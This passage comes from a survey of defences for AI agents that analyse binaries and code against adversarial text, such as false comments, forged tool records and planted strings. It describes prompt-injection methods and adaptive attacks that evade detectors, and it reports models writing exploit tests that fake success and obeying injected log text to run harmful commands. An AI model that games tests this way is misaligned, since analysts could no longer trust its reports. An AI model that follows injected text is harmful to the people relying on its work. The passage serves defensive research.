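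Precision also depends on how common adversarial text is. One false alarm among 36 benign texts is a rate of 2.8 per cent. If an analyst screened 10,000 texts, ten of them adversarial, the classifier would catch all ten at the same rates but also raise about 278 false alarms, and its precision would fall from 83 to about 3.5 per cent. The benign programs in the test were simple C exercises. Larger programs often contain web pages or documentation, which might set off either detector more often.

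### Which output the detector inspects

Crawford and McClure also ran the classifier on 20 programs whose forged records had all misled Qwen3-8B. It flagged all 20 when it inspected the list of strings in each file. When it inspected decompiled code, it flagged only 15 of the 24 functions that contained a forged record. (Four of the programs had two such functions.)

If one flagged function is enough to stop an analysis, between five and nine of the 20 programs would have passed the second check. Crawford and McClure do not explain the difference. The cause may be that averaging over a whole function dilutes the forged record with ordinary code.

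The weaker result matters more, because the agent read the forged record in decompiled code. Checking the string listing protects the agent only if everything the agent reads later also appears in that listing. Crawford and McClure conclude that defenders need to check the decompiler's output as well.

Both checks were vulnerable to an adaptive attacker. A search found text that misled the agent and evaded the string check for all 20 programs and the decompiled-code check for 13 of them.

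*AgentShield* (2026) tested two ready-made, general-purpose classifiers on 284 attacks and 177 harmless prompts in several languages, and both did very badly outside English. One of them, Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, missed almost every attack. This is a practical problem for program analysis because the Workers script that Cloudflare found in March 2026 had comments in several languages.

### After an alarm

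If a detector stops the analysis, an attack meant to cause a false report leaves the analysis unfinished instead. This is usually better, provided that a person learns of it. If the system drops the suspicious tool result and continues, the agent also loses the real code in that result.

Removing only the adversarial part avoids this. According to *PISanitizer* (2025), removal should stop the attack, run quickly compared with the main model, and leave the useful content intact. Some systems use a second language model to delete the suspicious text. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) points out that this adds a delay, and that an attacker can write text that manipulates the second model into keeping it.

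Removing adversarial text without reporting it also hides evidence, because a forged record of a tool call is itself a reason for suspicion and should appear in the final report.

### The dispute over removing comments

Source code allows a simpler approach, because a program can delete every comment without changing what the code does. Cloudflare recommends doing this before a model assesses a script and calls it "trivial but highly effective", but does not report testing it. In Cloudflare's experiment, very large numbers of false comments made detection more likely, so deleting comments can also remove a warning sign.

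Thornton tested removal and advises against it. In 4,646 further evaluations, four commercial models reviewed flawed programs containing adversarial comments, with one of four defences applied each time. The table gives the share of flaws the models caught.

| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek Chat | Sonar Pro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
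| Remove all comments | 96.9% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 93.2% |
| Review with and without comments, combine findings | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| Warn the model about suspicious comments | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| Add findings from static-analysis tools | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |

Removing comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate by four percentage points and Sonar Pro's by one. Thornton concludes that weaker models depend on the context that comments provide.

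The evidence for this is weak. Once the comments are removed, a model reads the same code as in the version that never had any, so its detection rates on the two should be about equal. DeepSeek Chat's were, at 89.0 per cent each, but Sonar Pro's rate was 5.1 points lower after removal than on the uncommented version, and GPT-5.2's was 2.9 points higher. Differences of this size can evidently arise from chance or from the choice of programs, so DeepSeek Chat's four-point loss may not be a real effect.

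The defended and undefended figures also seem to cover different sets of programs. Thornton reports that the warnings about suspicious comments recovered none of the flaws that the models had missed without a defence. The overall detection rate therefore could not have risen on the same programs, but it rose from 92.5 to 95.1 per cent. A likely reason is that the defended runs included the more elaborate comments, which Thornton had written only for 30 programs with relatively easy flaws. This probably raised the detection rates for the other defences too.

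The 96.9 per cent result for static-analysis findings shows that models make good use of correct hints, but not how they would cope with a tool that missed the flaw, as Slither and Mythril missed every drain in Schefold's contracts. Thornton gave the models the findings and line numbers from conventional analysis tools, after confirming that such tools could detect every flaw in the collection. The keyword scoring could also count a repeated hint as a detection.

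Even so, Cloudflare and Thornton could both be right, because they use models for different tasks. Cloudflare wants to know whether a script is malicious. If it is, the attacker probably wrote the comments too, so they are unreliable. The code shows what the script does, so a model loses little without them. Thornton's models looked for a mistake in a program that might have been written in good faith. Often the mistake is that the code doesn't do what was intended, and comments may be the only record of that intent. For example, a permission check that lets every employee read a file is a flaw only if the file was meant to be private.

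Deleting comments doesn't remove adversarial text from names, stored strings or a pull request's description. In the pull-request tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, removing one kind of text often left the same false claim in another. Cloudflare also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones, which would remove accurate names along with misleading ones.

### Removing only claims that the model cannot check

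Wu and Nita-Rotaru ruled out deleting all comments, because earlier research found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities. They tried four other defences against their adaptive comments. Three leave the comments in place, and the attacker could revise the comments in response to each one. The table shows the share of correct detections that the attack still overturned.

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
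|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| The same, with reasoning from the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| A separate review without comments first | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |

The instruction more than halved the attack's success against Vul-RAG but hardly changed it against the other detectors. Those detectors often cited the instruction and labelled the comment untrustworthy, then used its claim anyway. OpenVul and VulTrial, for example, later restated the claim as fact in their reasoning.

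A separate review protects the first verdict because the detector reaches it before any comment enters the context window. The separate review worked completely for VulnLLM-R but did little for VulTrial, whose agents debate each finding and could argue that the first review had been wrong.

In the fourth defence, another language model decides whether the visible code can confirm or refute each comment, and deletes those that can't be checked this way. Only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of adversarial comments got past this filter, depending on the detector under attack.

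That is the best result of the four, but it is not comparable with the table because it is a percentage of comments rather than functions. If 2.5 per cent of comments pass and an attacker writes ten for each function, as many as 25 per cent of functions could have one that passes. Wu and Nita-Rotaru also did not let the attacker revise the comments to get past the filter. A new attack might use claims that look checkable but that the detector fails to check. The filter would also delete many honest comments, since a true statement about another part of the system is as hard to confirm from one file as a false one.

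### Marking untrusted text

Marking keeps all the text but labels it. In the best-known version, spotlighting, the software that calls the model puts markers around untrusted text, or re-encodes it, and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside. This adds little overhead and needs no change to the model.

However, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that marking guarantees nothing by itself if the original text can be recovered from the marked text. For every way a model might react to unmarked text, there is a possible model that reacts to the marked text in the same way. A model that never obeys marked text is safe from injected instructions, but no analysis of the surrounding software can establish that a given model behaves this way.

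Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of such defences. They turned three existing tests of agents' abilities into tests of prompt injection, and let an attacking model revise each adversarial text up to 12 times. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. An attack counted as successful if the agent took the action that the attacker wanted.

| Type of task | Attack success, unmarked | Attack success, marked | Task score without attacks, unmarked | Task score without attacks, marked | Extra tokens |
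|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant | 50.0% | 25.0% | 82.5% | 80.4% | 9% |
| Customer service | 45.9% | 20.0% | 96.0% | 92.6% | 14% |
| Command line | 44.4% | 37.8% | 82.2% | 77.8% | 12% |

Marking roughly halved the attack success rate in the first two settings. It helped least and reduced ability most in command-line work, which is the closest of the three to program analysis. The two success rates there match 20 and 17 out of 45 attacks, a difference of three attacks.

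None of these attacks tried to make the model give a false report about a program, and marking is probably less suitable against attacks that do. *PARSE* (2026) notes that marking gives the model no useful signal when adversarial text resembles ordinary document content, as the invented audit report in one of Schefold's contracts does. Everything in a suspicious binary is untrusted, so true and false strings are both marked, and the marks do not help the model tell them apart. Gaslight's imitation markers suggest that its author also anticipated some kind of marking.

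A model that distrusts all marked text may also miss information it needs. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) adapted 89 command-line tasks so that a necessary detail appeared only in something the agent would come across, such as a code comment or a README file, with an irrelevant instruction next to it. GPT-5.5 used the detail to complete the task in 85 per cent of the cases counted, but ignored the instruction in only 27 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 used the detail to complete the task in 77 per cent and ignored the instruction in 94 per cent. The researchers also tried six defences against prompt injection, which mostly suppressed the useful detail along with the irrelevant instruction.

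### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to resolve conflicts between instructions according to their source. OpenAI ranks the system's instructions first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and finally any in tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with all those ranked above it.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5-mini to follow this ranking more strictly. Each exercise has a simple rule from a high-ranked source, such as a requirement to include a certain word. An attacking model then writes a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-mini break the rule, and revises it after seeing the result. A short program checks the answer and rewards GPT-5-mini for keeping the rule. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so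 that GPT-5-mini does not learn to refuse everything. When the researchers left these out, the average score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

Training raised the model's score on an internal set of fixed prompt injections from 0.44 to 1.00, meaning that the trained model resisted every attack in the set. The researchers also paid people to attack both versions and revise their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of 271 tasks with the original model and on 11.7 per cent of 265 tasks with the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked the answers, the rate fell to 7.1 per cent. The human attackers worked on the simple rule-keeping exercises, so their success rates are not directly comparable with the scores on the fixed injections. Their successes do show that the trained model did not always keep to the ranking.

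The training modestly reduced performance on some measures. Performance on science and mathematics questions stayed about the same, but GPT-5-mini's win rate in comparisons with the older model o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Models are generally worse at putting a user's request above text from a tool than at putting the system's instructions above a user's. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, they followed the system's instructions over the user's in 84.6 per cent of cases, but the user's request over text from a tool in only 69.6 per cent. Several models were also better at refusing an unauthorised action than at ignoring injected text that told them to change the facts in their answer. Ignoring such text matters more in program analysis,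 because an attacker can cause a false report without any unauthorised action. Ranking instructions by source also does not help against a false comment that contains no instruction.

### Why tests on fixed attacks overstate protection

Developers may have trained a defence on the same fixed texts later used to test it, or on similar ones. A good result then shows that the defence stops known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and write a new one.

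Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo, a common set of simulated office tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time when untrusted text was marked, while adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time and adaptive ones 96 per cent. Of four detectors, three let through more than 90 per cent of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71 per cent.

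Other studies find smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful attack of each kind on each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for the adaptive ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adaptive text raised the success rate against the DRIFT defence on GPT-4o-mini from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent.

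The number of attempts explains part of the gap between fixed and adaptive results. The people who attacked OpenAI's trained model succeeded in 0.4 per cent of attempts, but they made an average of 52 attempts per task and eventually succeeded on 11.7 per cent of tasks.

Adaptive tests can overstate protection too, because they measure only the attacks that the researchers found. Wang and colleagues allowed 12 revisions, and their success rates against marked text are far below the 95 per cent that Nasr and colleagues reached, although the tasks and models also differed. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to write the attacks, the success rate was only 29 per cent, because the model refused to write many of them. *RAISED* (2026), which describes another training method, reports an adaptive search that mostly failed because no early attempt succeeded, so the search had nothing to improve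 on. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

Fixed tests still show how well a defence works against attackers who do not adapt. For example, a simple text search would find every copy of FRUITSHELL's comment. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a larger defence.

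## Controlling tool use and evidence outside the model

Filters and training are meant to stop adversarial text from influencing the model. Another kind of defence limits the effects of the text that still gets through. The model proposes actions and makes claims about the program, but ordinary software with fixed rules determines which actions may run and which claims the agent's report may present as established.

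The main test of this approach in program analysis is the July 2026 study by Santos-Grueiro. It introduced RARE-Bench, a set of small programs for measuring how text in a binary misleads an analysis, and RARE-Guard, four checks that run outside the model. ("RARE" stands for representation-confusion attacks in reverse engineering, the study's name for the problem.)

### Roles that an observation has not earned

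A string that Ghidra extracts from a binary is only an observation, but the agent may obey it, cite it as proof or save it as a fact. Santos-Grueiro calls this step a *promotion*, which is invalid if the string lacks the authority or support its new role requires.

*Authority confusion* occurs when the agent treats text from the binary as an instruction from the analyst. For example, the binary might contain the string "This program only reads settings. Network checks are unnecessary." The agent can safely quote this string or take it as a reason to look at the network code, but it fails if it skips the checks because of it.

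*Evidence confusion* occurs when weak or repeated observations appear to prove a claim, whether or not they contain an instruction.

*Stored-state confusion*, which Santos-Grueiro calls tainted-state promotion, involves notes that an agent keeps for later. The agent may save a guess about a program's malware family in one session and read it back as a confirmed finding in the next, without any new evidence.

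These mistakes can follow one another. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of general agents, gives an example in which an attack copies a forged approval from an untrusted document into an agent's saved history. A later task may then treat the approval as real permission.

Security logs pose a similar problem, because they record what attackers sent. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on logs containing adversarial text. Direct commands to override the model's instructions were ineffective, but the model was much easier to mislead when summarising logs than when classifying them or recommending a response. GPT-4o-mini is small and old, but the result for summarising is relevant because a report on a program is also a summary.

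### One string counted three times

Suppose a harmless binary contains a string naming a capability the binary does not have, such as stealing passwords. One tool lists the string. A decompiler shows it as a constant assigned to a variable. A third tool copies it into a field for hints about what the program can do. The model now has three accurate records of the same string, and it may write that the program steals passwords and cite all three.

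The three records describe the same bytes at the same location, which Santos-Grueiro calls their *exact root*. Changing that one string would change all three records, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond what one of them provides.

The tools sometimes report different locations, for instance when one record describes a string and another describes data derived from it. These records have different exact roots but a *common ancestor*, so counting them separately would be the same mistake. A recording of the program opening a password file during a run would be new evidence, because it comes from a separate event and concerns behaviour.

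Agreement between tools is more useful when the tools make errors. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes a system in which agents using radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja and IDA Pro examine a binary in turn, each with instructions to verify or reject the earlier agents' findings. In one test, radare2 replaced a slash in a server address with an underscore, and Ghidra's correct version exposed the error. In another, the agents rejected a "download" command that existed only in Binary Ninja's output.

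Comparing the four tools' output is unlikely to expose a false string stored by the program's author, because all four should copy it correctly. Each agent also sees the previous agents' findings, so the four opinions are not independent, although SentinelOne calls the tools independent analysts. Working in sequence helped in one test, where only the Ghidra agent found some hidden strings at first and the others confirmed them when asked about them specifically. SentinelOne does not report a test with adversarial text.

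### The four checks

RARE-Guard gives every observation an identifier. A table outside the model records which tool made the observation, who controls its contents, where in the program it came from and what kind of evidence it is. The model can cite identifiers but cannot edit the table. A claim that cites an unknown identifier fails.

Tool Authorization, the check on actions, receives a structured request that names a tool, its arguments, the purpose and the observations behind it. It compares the request with a list of permitted tools, the analyst's permissions and resource limits, then allows or denies it. For example, it denies requests for unrestricted shell access or for contact with a network address that the attacker chose. But it cannot determine whether a permitted action is sensible, so text in the binary can still lead the agent to spend its time on the wrong functions.

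Support Gate receives a claim and the identifiers of the observations that the model cites for it, then checks whether those observations are of a kind that can support the claim. A string is enough to show that certain text is in the file. A claim that the program has a capability may require reachable code, and a claim that the program did something may require an event recorded during a run. If the evidence is too weak, the check downgrades the claim to a hypothesis or marks the support as insufficient, but keeps the underlying observation. It cannot detect that several suitable records are copies of one another.

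Provenance Gate groups records that passed Support Gate and have the same exact root. A broader version also groups records with a common ancestor. Both versions then apply the support rule again, counting each group once. In the password example, three records become one, which is too few to pass. The check relies entirely on the links in the table, so it misses any unrecorded connection.

State Gate handles notes that the agent wants to save or reuse. It keeps each statement linked to its status, its evidence and a mark showing whether it depends on untrusted material. A hypothesis can become a validated finding only if new evidence passes the claim checks, and rereading the note does not count as new evidence. State Gate cannot repair a false claim that has already passed those checks. It also cannot reliably recover the links if other software has turned the note into plain text.

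In the workflow study, Santos-Grueiro found that the models' free-text answers still repeated false claims that the check had downgraded. He therefore had ordinary software write the final report from the checked claims alone. The report can then include only claims that fit the structure, which may be awkward for an analyst who wants a narrative account of the program.

### The exploratory study

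Santos-Grueiro ran three separate studies. The broadest used 30 programs in four versions each, four models, four interfaces, three tasks and two repeats:

120 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 11,520 calls

The plainest interface had no protection. The most elaborate one combined stronger instructions, labelled data, removal of suspicious text and a check on the finished answer. With each interface, the models gave 480 answers about adversarial programs in which the mistake the attacker wanted was possible. They made that mistake in 38 answers (7.9 per cent) with the plainest interface and in 28 (5.8 per cent) with the most elaborate one.

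The comparison does not show which component helped, because several changed together. The final check cannot explain the difference, since it corrected none of the 28 mistakes. In 25 cases it had examined a different part of the answer. An interface that added only instructions produced 347 answers out of 480 that were safe, correct and properly formatted, compared with 344 for the elaborate one.

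Santos-Grueiro also compared answers about the clean and adversarial versions of each program. In the 374 pairs that he could score under both interfaces, the elaborate interface did better by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 15.6). However, he could score only 1,778 of the study's 5,760 pairs, and he defined exactly what counted as a mistake after collecting the answers. The study did not test RARE-Guard's four checks, and he treats its results as exploratory.

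### The test on 20 new programs

For the next study, Santos-Grueiro wrote 20 new programs and finalised the false claims, rules and scoring before running the models. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each analysed every program, giving 40 cases per condition.

Presenting the binary's text only as data, instead of mixing it into the rest of the input, cut the models' unsafe proposals from 35 of 40 cases to 15. Tool Authorization denied all 15 and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst. Even with their tool use allowed, the models completed the analyst's task in only 8 of those 40 cases.

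For the claim checks, Santos-Grueiro applied both sets of rules to identical drafts, so random variation in the models' answers could not affect the comparison. The false claims rested on several records of one string. Support Gate validated 23 of the 40 false claims because it counted these records separately, while Provenance Gate grouped them and validated none. Both validated all 40 true claims.

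In a further check, Santos-Grueiro gave each record a different invented root, which removed the links between them. Provenance Gate then made the same decisions as Support Gate in all 384 cases he replayed. The improvement therefore came from the links between records.

A working check had to produce the fall from 23 to zero, because every false claim rested on a single origin and the rule required more support than that. The 23 is more informative because it measures how often the models wrote a draft that a simple count would accept. All the true claims were retained, but they had suitable evidence by design, so this result does not show how the check would treat genuine findings with little evidence.

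Across eight conditions with the text shown only as data, the number of answers that were both correct and safe rose from 130 to 153 out of 320 (40.6 to 47.8 per cent), so more than half were still incorrect, unsafe or both.

### The workflow with three analysis tools

The last study used 16 more programs and real output from three tools: Ghidra, r2pipe (a scripting interface to radare2) and angr (a framework for analysing binaries). It consisted of 688 calls to the same two models. In the main test, the models received all three tools' output together. In a smaller test on eight of the programs, they received one tool's output at a time.

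| Output shown to the model | False claims validated by Support Gate | False claims validated by Provenance Gate | True claims validated by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tools | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Ghidra only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| r2pipe only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| angr only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The false claims passed Support Gate only when the model received the tools' output together. Using a single tool is still a poor solution, because many true claims lacked enough evidence to pass with r2pipe or angr alone. The study does not explain why the models cited more records in the combined version. Repetition may have made the claim more convincing, but the prominence of the records and the tool names changed at the same time.

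In 16 of the 32 combined cases, the three records had the same exact root, and grouping by location was enough to reject the false claims. In the other 16, the tools had assigned different roots to records with a common ancestor. Grouping by location left these 16 false claims validated, and only the broader rule rejected them.

Neither gate eliminated ordinary mistakes. Both validated a false claim in 6 of 32 cases with clean programs and in 4 of 32 with programs that contained harmless extra text. Provenance Gate is meant to stop double counting, which did not cause these errors.

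This study provides little evidence about the other two checks. The models never proposed the planted unsafe action, so Tool Authorization had nothing to deny. In the notes test, the models tried to save an unproved claim as validated in 8 of 16 cases, and the claim checks downgraded all 8 before storage. State Gate then preserved the status of all 16 notes. But when the models later read the notes without new evidence, they never tried to upgrade one, even when the notes had lost their labels, so the study did not test whether State Gate would stop such an upgrade.

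### What the studies leave open

Santos-Grueiro wrote the small, harmless Linux programs in RARE-Bench, so it was known which claims were false and where every record came from. Analysts of real malware don't have this information. The agents also followed a short, fixed procedure with a closed list of tools, and nobody revised the adversarial text in response to the checks. Adversarial text cannot change fixed rules, but an attacker who knew the rules could look for situations they do not cover.

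The false claims that the two gates checked credited programs with capabilities they lacked. A malware author is more likely to want a report that omits a real capability, but the claim checks examine only the claims that the model makes. If a model overlooked the password theft in a program, every statement in its report could pass and the report would still mislead the analyst.

Separate origins also do not prove that evidence is independent. One person may have written every string in a binary, and two strings at different locations can repeat the same false claim. The table might not link them because the tools detected no connection. Santos-Grueiro claims only that Provenance Gate groups known dependencies. Requiring a suitable kind of evidence is better protection here, since no number of strings can establish that the program runs a piece of code.

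Recording provenance is harder in a less controlled system. Zhang and colleagues built a gate for general agents that tracks data by matching copied fragments of text. In tests with business tools, rewriting a parameter got data past the gate. The matching also caused denials in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. A program analysis agent constantly decodes, shortens and rephrases what it reads, so it would probably run into both problems.

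### Whether rules or the model should decide

Moving the decision outside the model can worsen the result if the rules are crude. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) compared two ways of identifying malware among 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. In one, the model gave the verdict directly. In the other, it listed suspicious or reassuring features, and a fixed formula turned their categories and severity into a score. The direct verdict was more accurate for all six models tested, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points.

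The formula let Choi see how each claim affected the score and recalculate old verdicts under new rules without calling the model again. But it did not reliably protect against adversarial text, which can change the claims the formula scores and therefore the verdict. When Choi added text resembling instructions to the evidence for malicious programs, the average effect across three models was unclear, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the formula lost 28 of its 44 correct alerts. Some of the losses may have been random, since repeated runs of the same system gave inconsistent alerts on 10 of 30 Windows programs.

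The result is different when the software that makes the decision examines the code itself, which Choi's formula does not do. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a language model reconstructs the surrounding code that a conventional analyser needs, and the analyser then decides whether a warning about a bug is real. Letting the model decide instead often removed more false alarms, but every model tested also dismissed some confirmed bugs. Other software can also check parts of what the model produces, for example by rejecting limits on the input that the model has invented.

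Some facts are easy to check outside the model. A string in a binary can name any company as the program's maker, but a valid digital signature requires that company's private key. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI: Adversarial Legitimacy Injection in Binary Input*, recommend that the software collecting the evidence verify such signatures and tell the model whether a claimed identity is confirmed, unconfirmed or contradicted. (Wu and Nita-Rotaru's study of false comments is a different paper with the same short name.)

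Choi, Jung and colleagues tested only a simpler defence, an instruction to treat the binary's statements about itself as unproved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified 35 programs as malicious. After the researchers added a false product description to each, it called 29 of them benign without the instruction and 15 with it. The remaining errors are a good reason to verify a program's identity outside the model, but the researchers did not measure how much that would help. A missing signature would prove little, because plenty of legitimate software is unsigned.

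### What running the program can add

Running a program can settle some questions that reading its code cannot. A trace of the hello-world program would have shown it printing a greeting and no Fibonacci numbers, contradicting the agent's report. In RARE-Guard, a recorded event of this kind can support a claim about what the program did.

The text a program prints still comes from its author and can contain instructions. In *LogJack* (2026), adversarial text in cloud logs led six of eight models to run harmful commands while debugging, but the two Claude models did not. An agent that runs a program therefore needs the same controls on what it reads afterwards.

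Running code is especially useful for checking a suspected security flaw, because a test can try to trigger the flaw. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the test and ordinary software runs it in an isolated container with limited memory and a two-minute time limit. The system labels the result as confirmed, not reproduced, blocked, inconclusive or error. These separate labels prevent a test that failed to start from counting as evidence that the code is safe.

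A test that appears to succeed still needs checking. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had language models write tests for 20 known flaws in Java projects. Of 338 runs, 116 produced a test that looked successful when executed. A comparison with the known location of each flaw showed that only 65 of these tests had reached the vulnerable code. The other 51 had produced the expected signal in other ways, such as printing the success message without triggering the flaw. The models had written both the tests and the conditions for printing that message, so the signal was not fully independent evidence of success.

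Using one model to find a flaw and confirm it creates a similar dependence. The system in *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) requires evidence from a run before it labels a flaw confirmed, but GPT-5.4-nano both finds and confirms the flaws. The paper acknowledges that the model may repeat an error when it confirms a flaw. A second model might help, though two models that read the same false comment could make the same mistake.

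A test environment that simulates a system poorly can also make a harmless flaw look exploitable or hide a real one. *Antiproof* (2026) notes that some systems are hard to simulate because they depend on particular hardware or an outside login service.

A run that shows a behaviour is much stronger evidence than a run that does not. Malware may wait, need a command from its operator or check for a virtual machine, as Skynet did. Choi ran each of 20 selected programs for 60 seconds and added the observations to the other evidence. The basic scoring system then flagged all seven malicious Windows programs, up from five, but only five of the seven malicious Linux programs, down from six. Twenty programs are too few to estimate the general benefit, but the Linux result shows that more evidence does not always produce a better verdict. When a run yields no usable observations, Choi's system marks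 the runtime evidence as unavailable, so that the model has no grounds for concluding that the program did nothing.
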